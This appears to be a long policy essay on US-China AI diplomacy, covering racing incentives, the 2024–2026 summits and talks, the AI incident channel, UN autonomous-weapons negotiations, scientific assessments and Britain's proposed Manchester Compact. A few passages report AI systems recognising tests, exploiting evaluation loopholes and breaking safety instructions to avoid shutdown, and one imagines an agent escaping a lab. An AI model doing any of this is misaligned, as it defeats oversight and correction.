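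Supporters of a halt acknowledge some of these drawbacks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the capacity to halt advanced AI development and eventually use it. They say a halt would be difficult to carry out and would delay AI's benefits, and that it might take decades of research before development could safely resume. They still prefer a halt to an American national project, which they think carries a high risk of war, lost control and lasting tyranny. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control would rate the two options very differently.

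In defence, the worry is that caution invites attack. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this view to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a great imbalance of power keeps the peace because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. A government that believes this will think a large lead makes everyone safer. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the weaker side has good reason to fight before the imbalance becomes permanent. Joint restraint would also leave neither side exposed to the other's superintelligence, so the main military risk is that someone cheats.

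### Why the leader might race anyway

The leader may value winning more than these payoffs reflect. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments mainly want to survive, but some may want to dominate. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump, who wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Researchers at RAND have studied how an early lead in AGI could turn into lasting economic dominance, which would make winning more valuable even without a war.

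If racing alone were worth 10 in the example instead of 5, then whenever *r* was below 30 per cent, a country would want to race if its rival held back. The game would no longer be a stag hunt. With *r* between 20 and 30 per cent, each side would want to be the only one racing, and might try to frighten the other into stopping. Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. That should reduce the value of entering a race, but it will not persuade a government that is confident of winning.

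A leader may also expect others to continue even if it stops. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. They also think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not, which they regard as just as bad as losing control. So they build it, even though they know it could destroy humanity.

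The reply is that an agreement could change the chance of a Chinese superintelligence. If limits and inspections brought it below 10 per cent, the same leaders would do better to hold back. Side payments might help too. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanges nuclear energy for restraint. Such a deal can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two states.

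Doubt about the danger is harder to answer. Experts disagree about how difficult superintelligence would be to control, and a sincere official could put the risk at 1 or 2 per cent. Katzke and Futerman can show such an official that a sudden leap to military dominance would make control harder than gradual progress would, but not that the risk is above 5 per cent, or whatever the real threshold is.

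*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the same argument, proposes that American and Chinese officials and technical experts start by working out a shared understanding of the dangers. The two sides would have trouble trusting each other's claims about the danger. A country that is behind gains from a halt, so its rival can dismiss its warnings as a tactic, and the leader's assurances that the danger is small are just as suspect because it gains from continuing. A warning from the leader, backed by evidence and a pause in its own work, would be much easier to believe.

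## Talks between the United States and China on AI, 2019–2026

Chinese and American experts were discussing the dangers of AI more than four years before their governments held official talks on the subject. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 dialogue. Such dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, often with their governments' knowledge. By June 2026 the two institutions had held 14 rounds and produced three reports on AI terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Tsinghua centre.

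The experts spent time on terminology because two governments can endorse the same sentence and expect different things from it. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, would like the two countries to extend a promise they have made about nuclear weapons to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He suggests that Track 2 experts start identifying these systems. They might include a conventional missile that can reach an enemy's command bunker, or a cyber weapon that can shut down a power grid. If Washington counted only the missile and Beijing counted both, Beijing could accuse Washington of breaking the promise when Washington believed it had kept it.

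Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading, whatever their politics. She has seen this first-hand, but people who keep attending such meetings are more likely than most to think cooperation is worthwhile. Experts' views can also take years to become policy. The Soviet scientists who met Americans in the 1960s understood the case against missile defences years before their government agreed to limit them. The American and Chinese governments have not settled on common terms either. In 2026 they used "strategic stability" to mean different things and had different names for AI.

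### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the meeting as a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

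Sun judges the Geneva meeting more favorably, calling it a cautious but meaningful step that made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. "Standing item" seems too strong, since the two sides did not formally discuss the risks of AI again for two years, according to the aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Presidents Biden and Xi did reach one understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That condition could be met even if a president had almost no chance to question an AI system's advice. For example, a system might detect an apparent attack in satellite data and recommend retaliation within six minutes, and the decision would still be a human one if the president gave the order. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command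 systems is unrealistic, and he wants the two sides to go through those systems step by step and agree on red lines.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy. The announcement was therefore not an act of collective restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this a good model for future understandings.

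A sceptic could fairly call such a statement worthless, because neither side gave up anything to make it and neither can inspect the other's command software to verify it. Nixon's 1969 renunciation of germ weapons was also something his government wanted to do anyway, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from expanding its own programme.

But unlike with germ warfare, both leaders have a selfish reason to comply, because a leader who hands the nuclear launch decision to a machine gives up some of his own power. A government that feared its rival had automated its nuclear forces might feel it had to fire sooner in a crisis. The statement, as a public denial, could also ease that fear a little, even without proof.

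The 2024 statement is thus better evidence that the two governments share an interest than that they would make sacrifices for it. It would count as a first step if they later promised to forgo something they would find harder to give up.

### The return to talks in May 2026

Sun writes that the competition remained intense after Donald Trump returned to office, although both governments said at a leaders' meeting in Busan in 2025 that they would continue to cooperate on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release the model to the public. The company gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems.

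Trump visited Beijing the following month. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, but it said nothing about the agenda. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Officials announced only that the two sides would talk, although some reports described a signed AI pact.

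Bessent's agenda resembled early discussions of nuclear non-proliferation, when Washington and Moscow found it easier to focus on other countries' nuclear weapons than on their own. Xiao gives a similar reason for cooperating. She thinks neither the United States nor China would benefit if small groups could use AI to make biological weapons.

### The two meanings of "strategic stability"

At the Beijing summit, the two presidents also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May. China's statements used almost the same phrase. It sounds as if it came from nuclear strategy, but it covers much more than the nuclear balance, and the two governments explained it differently.

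*China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Liu's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the American and Chinese accounts of the agreement. The White House stressed trade and called two new joint boards, for trade and investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that stability meant keeping competition within "proper limits", respecting each country's system and path of development, and respecting China's "core interests", above all Taiwan. Xi had warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. The American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

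| | In nuclear strategy | In Washington, 2026 | In Beijing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should be stable | The balance between two arsenals | Trade, investment and contact between leaders | The whole relationship |
| What keeps it stable | Each side can retaliate after an attack | Regular bargaining on fair and reciprocal terms | Limits on competition, and respect for core interests |
| What might upset it | A shield that blocks retaliation | A sudden halt to exports of rare earths | American support for Taiwan's independence |

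The last row gives examples that follow from each meaning, and these matter for AI. An American official might think that new limits on chip exports have nothing to do with strategic stability, while a Chinese official could see them as an attack on China's path of development, and so as a breach of what the two presidents had agreed.

Bishop (2026), in *US-China summit outcomes; Constructive relationship of strategic stability*, traces China's meaning to Xi's earlier attempts to get Washington to accept a "new type" of relationship between major powers, which previous American governments had resisted. Da Wei, who directs the Tsinghua centre, says the United States had never before agreed to a concept for the relationship that China had proposed. Chinese leaders, for their part, used to reject competition as a description of the relationship, but Xi now accepts the description as long as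 the two sides manage the competition, according to Rust (2026) in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*.

Liu calls the phrase a "mutually useful ambiguity", much like the "creative misunderstanding" that Maurer found behind the American position on the ABM Treaty. But that treaty fixed the number of interceptors and launch sites, so people could support it for opposite reasons and still know what it required. The phrase the presidents agreed on in Beijing had no such terms, so nobody could say which new chip, missile or AI model would violate it.

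The two governments have not agreed on what stability means for nuclear weapons either. Rust explains that China has long wanted the United States to accept that the two are mutually vulnerable. Chinese experts doubt that it will, especially since Washington announced Golden Dome, a missile shield intended to work against large nuclear powers as well as small ones. Boudreaux and colleagues think that mutual vulnerability helped make the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. If they are right, Washington and Beijing have a weaker basis for agreement than Washington and Moscow had, because Washington has not acknowledged that it and Beijing are mutually vulnerable.

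Some Chinese strategists also see the new stability as temporary. A state-linked think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, wrote in May that the two countries had entered a phase of "strategic stalemate". Bishop expects China to use the calm to reduce its dependence on the United States, and he quotes another analyst who thinks both sides may be trying to gain time. Such a truce could still help AI safety, but neither side would want to give up much during it.

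### A dialogue with two names

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American officials discussed AI again in September 2026, during economic and trade talks. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit a few days later. Each government published a short text on AI at the end of the visit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

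Trump's new name for AI was "super intelligence," or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the two sides had agreed to use it. Beijing's text did not use the term. When a journalist asked about the difference, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson politely avoided adopting it, saying that China respected the American wording and that the two sides could go on discussing the matter (Zhao, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*).

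This difference in meaning is harmless while the governments are only arranging meetings, but it could cause trouble in an agreement that set limits. If a future agreement required both countries to "keep superintelligence under human control", a researcher would apply the requirement only to AI far beyond human ability, which may not exist yet, while an official who followed the White House's usage would apply it to every chatbot and drone. Negotiators who wanted a loophole could choose whichever reading suited them.

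The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. Xiao worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an experimental Chinese agent escaped from a laboratory and damaged American hospital networks, a prompt warning from Beijing might prevent a dangerous response. But Berkowitz notes that the governments had not explained which incidents would call for a warning or what it should contain. By 17 November they had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

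These gaps could make the channel harmful in some crises, as an example with invented numbers shows. American officials detect a serious AI-driven intrusion from China and think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They believe that Beijing would send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, and would falsely claim an accident after 30 per cent of attacks. Out of 200 such intrusions:

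| | Beijing sends a warning | Beijing says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accidents | 90 | 10 |
| 100 attacks | 30 | 70 |

A warning raises the chance that an incident was an accident from 50 to 75 per cent, because 90 of the 120 warnings are genuine. Silence lowers it to 12.5 per cent, because only 10 of the 80 silent cases are accidents. Silence therefore looks like a sign of guilt once a channel exists, whereas the Americans could have inferred nothing from it without one. If Chinese officials had thought the incident too small to report, or had not yet noticed it, the Americans could draw the wrong conclusion with more confidence than if there were no channel. The two sides would reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what to report.

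Beijing might also stop answering for reasons unrelated to AI. Rust describes a long-standing dispute over how to handle crises. Washington wants safety arrangements to keep working regardless of other disputes, and complains that China suspends them to protest American actions elsewhere. Beijing complains that Washington asks for guardrails and then provokes the crises that make them necessary. In May 2026, Trump was delaying a $12 billion arms sale to Taiwan, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". If he approved the sale, China might suspend the AI dialogue, and its silence in an emergency would then be very hard to interpret.

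The September texts also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, since officers might be the first to notice an accident involving a military system.

### What the talks should try to achieve

American specialists disagree about how much to ask of such talks. MacCarthy and Schonander summarise two more ambitious proposals before rejecting both. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI in cyberattacks, biology and military escalation.

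MacCarthy and Schonander propose more modest talks, in which technical experts from both governments would regularly exchange their methods for testing models, preventing misuse and keeping systems under control. Each side would do its own safety work regardless of what the other did, an approach they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it "parallel" action. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to reach a common understanding of a short list of risks, but they do not seek a binding treaty or even shared norms. Red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

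Their proposal reverses RAND's claim by treating shared understanding as a product of the talks rather than a condition for holding them. Something similar happened in the missile negotiations, where the two sides worked out many of their common definitions while bargaining. The proposal also requires little of either government, so it is more likely to last through a bad year in the relationship.

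Parallel action is weak because it covers only what each side would do anyway. If racing is a stag hunt, technical exchanges could be enough, since they would give each side a better idea of how seriously the other takes the danger. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, that reassurance would not help. Better safety methods might even encourage racing by making it look less dangerous, as the model by Stafford and colleagues suggests. McGuire's approach would at least address the prisoner's dilemma, but the two governments have shown no sign of wanting to negotiate on those terms.

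### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he did not commit to slowing the development of AI.

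Before the leaders met, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI without China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in this field, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua presented this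 as Xi's own view, but it reported that both sides had agreed to draw up a plan for building the relationship of strategic stability.

The two versions are compatible, since a general principle of human control would cover military decisions too. Chinese officials may also prefer not to publicise a commitment about their armed forces. But the only evidence for the specific promise is one American official's account, so it is less well supported than the 2024 statement was.

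Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. In the fullest quotation, from *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, without waiting for an officer. The first standard could forbid that, while the second would probably allow it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the promise would work in practice.

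The Shenzhen promise would nevertheless go further than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024. It covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, much as Sun had proposed in May. It could also be harder to keep, because armies want autonomous weapons, while presidents do not want automated nuclear launches. This is some evidence that the 2024 statement was a first step. The evidence would be much stronger if Beijing published the same promise in its own words.

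It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue met separately in November, as both governments had said it would. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November, and Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention a session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have replaced the promised meeting. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two presidents agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence with great interest, but did not go into what the word meant.

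### How each government describes the danger

Xi usually describes the danger as a loss of human control. In Washington in September, he said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Before the Beijing summit, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". According to aisafetychina, the official newspaper *People's Daily* called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" just before that summit and listed them with climate change as a challenge the two countries share. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February.

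Chinese scholars describe the danger in more detail, although they do not speak for the government. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. This security dilemma and Xiao's concern about accidents that look like attacks together cover much of what Western strategists mean by AI stability.

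Trump mostly describes AI as a contest. He told reporters in Ireland in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). During Xi's visit that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, he listed super intelligence alongside farm products and energy as areas where the two countries could cooperate more.

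Bessent speaks more often about risk. In May he talked mainly about non-state actors, and by November he had added serious incidents, misunderstandings between the two governments and the need to keep humans in command. But he still treats these as problems to manage during the competition, and he does not describe the race itself as a danger.

The two governments have therefore moved closer to agreeing on the danger, which is the first of the four questions for the historical cases. Both now talk about accidents, misuse and human control. They have not publicly agreed on how likely a catastrophe is, and in the example of two racing powers this estimate decides whether each side would hold back. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together.

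Each side also has reason to doubt the other's warnings unless the side giving them sacrifices something by doing so. American companies came close to this in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI also held back some of its development. But Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, and Trump downplayed the need for any slowdown.

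Neither side wants to give up much to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals, even though both name this danger more readily than any other. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese companies release almost all their models openly, so anyone can download and modify them, which makes it hard to preserve the developer's safety controls. They advise Washington not to press China on this, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Trump administration also encourages open models and has praised their "geostrategic value". The two governments would eventually have to decide when a model is too capable to release openly if they made a pact to keep dangerous models away from outsiders.

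### Chips, copying and export controls

While the two governments discussed safety, they continued to fight over access to the best AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and it tightened those limits shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new limits would test the improved relationship. In June the American government had also ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most capable models. It later lifted the order for one but reserved the stronger one for approved American users.

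Americans complain of theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that before Trump's trip to Beijing, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI. A company can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on that model's answers.

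These disputes affect whether each side could see joint restraint as fair. If Washington asked for a joint halt to the most advanced AI while keeping the export controls it imposes on China, Beijing would object as Moscow did to the Baruch Plan, because China would stop while it was behind and the United States would keep its lead and its better chips. American officials have the opposite worry about distillation. If Chinese companies can copy much of an American advance cheaply, the United States may give up a lead by pausing while China loses very little.

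MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks, and McGuire agrees, although he would tighten the controls. Separation would protect the talks from a dispute that could easily dominate them, as politics and trade did in Geneva. So far the governments have not kept the issues separate. The American side has put its treasury secretary in charge, and the September discussion of AI took place during trade talks. Cai accepts that the talks should have limits, but says that China would not let the United States alone define the rules for judging risk, and that nobody should use AI security as an all-purpose excuse for restricting trade and research.

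Separation would also leave negotiators with less to offer. The United States obtained the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly by dropping its plan for a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, which the Soviet Union feared more than anything else under negotiation. In AI, China may want access to chips more than anything else from the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out trading chips for Chinese limits on open models. An exchange of testing methods would not require such a trade, but a treaty that required China to stop while it was behind probably would.

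## Autonomous weapons, the UN panel and the Manchester Compact

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva without binding rules two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reportedly agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The 128 countries in the talks had spent thirteen years discussing how much a person has to do before a weapon counts as under human control, a question the two presidents left open.

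### Thirteen years in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In November 2013, its members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

Countries can agree on a ban even when the rules require consensus. In 1995 the same convention prohibited lasers designed to blind soldiers, before they had become common. But few armies wanted such lasers, and the United States gave up its own. Armies want autonomous drones much more. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can find its own target does not need the link.

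The governments in Geneva have never agreed on which weapons they are discussing. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has switched it on. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower category. To qualify, a weapon would have to be lethal, do its whole task without human control, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things its makers did not expect. A few examples show how far apart the two definitions are:

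| Weapon | American definition | China's 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that steers itself to a tank chosen by a soldier | Not autonomous | Not covered |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself | Autonomous | Not covered, because the crew can switch it off |
| A drone that circles and attacks any enemy radar it finds | Autonomous | Not covered, because it attacks only radars |
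| A drone that kills indiscriminately, learns as it goes and cannot be recalled | Autonomous | Covered |

China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition of these weapons would have let it sign such a ban without giving up anything it was likely to want.

Many other countries prefer to ask whether people keep "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. It can mean that an officer approves every strike, that an officer watches and can call off an attack, or only that someone chose the area, time and type of target beforehand. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to destroy any tank they find in a five-kilometre square during the next half hour. The first standard forbids this, the second forbids it if jamming has cut the link, and the third allows it. American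 governments have avoided the phrase and promised "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the commander to decide what is appropriate.

Russia has maintained throughout that the existing laws of war are enough. More than 100 states want a new law, and many of them support an approach the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021. That approach would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restrict the rest.

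Compliance would be hard to verify even with an agreed definition. A drone that needs its pilot's approval to fire might require only a software update to fire without it, so an inspector who examined it in peacetime could not tell how its owner would use it in a war.

### The decision of November 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) describes the American alternative, a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules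 and did not change its position after an all-night session.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, the conference settled for a weaker mandate, asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028. It left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Humanitarian groups were angrier and warned that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy, Foulkes (2026) reported for NPR in *Killer robots*.

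The countries reached this agreement mainly by postponing their dispute. They compromised on time, agreeing on two years when the seven countries wanted one and the Americans proposed five, but they did not compromise on legal force. Much the same thing had happened at the previous review conference in 2021, when most members wanted to negotiate a treaty, the United States offered a voluntary code of conduct, and everyone agreed to keep talking.

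Views have converged a little. In 2019 all the members, including the United States, Russia and China, accepted eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. By 2025 the chair's draft text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the word the Americans prefer, "judgement", with the one their critics prefer, "control". But each side can still interpret the phrase in its own way, as happened with "strategic stability" in Beijing.

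The majority could leave the consensus talks and write its own treaty. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after similar frustrations in the same forum. More than 160 countries joined, although the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty made landmines disreputable, and their use fell for many years. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never given up its mines. A ban on autonomous weapons that the strongest military powers did not join would probably have the same weakness, because the countries closest to a powerful non-member would feel least able to stay in.

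The Non-Proliferation Treaty developed in the opposite order, since the two superpowers agreed on most of a text and then took it to everyone else. In Geneva the smaller countries have supplied the text and most of the support for it, but they have had nothing to offer Washington or Moscow in exchange for restraint. This supports the RAND claim that the strongest powers need to see a benefit in holding back together. It is weaker evidence that they need a shared theory first, since Washington and Moscow took similar positions in Geneva without such a theory because each wanted the weapons.

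### Two assessments of the danger

Scientists have meanwhile tried to give governments a common picture of what AI can do and how it might go wrong. Two international bodies now publish regular assessments, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, 2023 | A General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
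| Who writes it | More than 30 writers, whom over 100 experts advise | 40 scientists serving in a personal capacity |
| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa |
| Subject | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
| United States | Commented on drafts but did not back the 2026 edition | Voted against appointing the members, two of whom are American |
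| China | Nominated an adviser | Two members |

Neither body recommends policies. In the second Safety Report, published in February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Models were also distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

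The UN panel published its first findings in July. Its members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Shein (2026) in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also noted that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share.

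A study the panel cites suggests that any annual assessment will struggle to keep up with AI progress. In the study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become between three and eight times as long in a year. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs between its annual reports.

Chinese institutions have welcomed both efforts. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the UN report as independent, scientific and non-politicised. China Daily, a state newspaper, highlighted the Safety Report's discussion of China's own framework for AI safety. Beijing gives up little through such praise, because neither document calls for it to stop anything.

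American objections have mostly been about who should govern AI. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. The United States did take part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, but only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

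The lack of American backing affects what governments do with the science more than it affects the quality of the science. American companies and academics helped to review the Safety Report, and Bengio and colleagues had full control of its content. But a president who has not endorsed an assessment can ignore it without political damage. Because of Bengio's double role, a government that thinks he exaggerates the danger can also dismiss both documents for the same reason.

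The mandates leave a larger gap, because the General Assembly barred the UN panel from considering AI for military purposes and the Safety Report has no chapter on military use. As a result, neither examines whether the race to build more capable AI could itself start a war. Together they cover AI that escapes control in some detail, but they include almost nothing on what would make two rivals safe from each other.

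The assessments also do not settle how dangerous the race is. A leader who put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent and one who put it at 10 per cent could both read the UN report without changing their estimates. For instance, the panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological attacks but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign-policy think tank, warn that new bodies such as the panel could turn out to be hollow.

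### How science helped to save the ozone layer

The best-known case in which scientific assessment led states to hold back is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments and chemical companies argued about this for a decade. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

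Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. An international assessment followed in 1986, led in part by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

They did so before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic hole. Research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements when the diplomats met in Montreal. Once the results were in, governments quickly tightened the limits. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The protocol requires expert panels to reassess the science at least every four years, so the agreement commissioned much of the work that produced the shared understanding.

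This sequence is encouraging for anyone who thinks governments can start with a weak AI agreement and strengthen it as evidence accumulates, but the incentives for cutting CFCs were very different. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring Americans benefits worth more than a hundred times its cost, mostly by preventing skin cancer. By the agency's figures, cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if the United States had acted alone. No country could use CFCs to dominate its rivals, and chemical companies such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes.

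An assessment was therefore enough to show the American government that restraint was in its own interest. In AI, a government also has to believe that its rivals will hold back. Science could still help if it showed the danger was so great that nobody should race, whatever others did. Otherwise, it can narrow disagreement about the danger, but it cannot supply trust or inspections.

### Britain's four guardrails

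Britain is now trying to turn the common concern into commitments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI might be close to a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, a group of the largest economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

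- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

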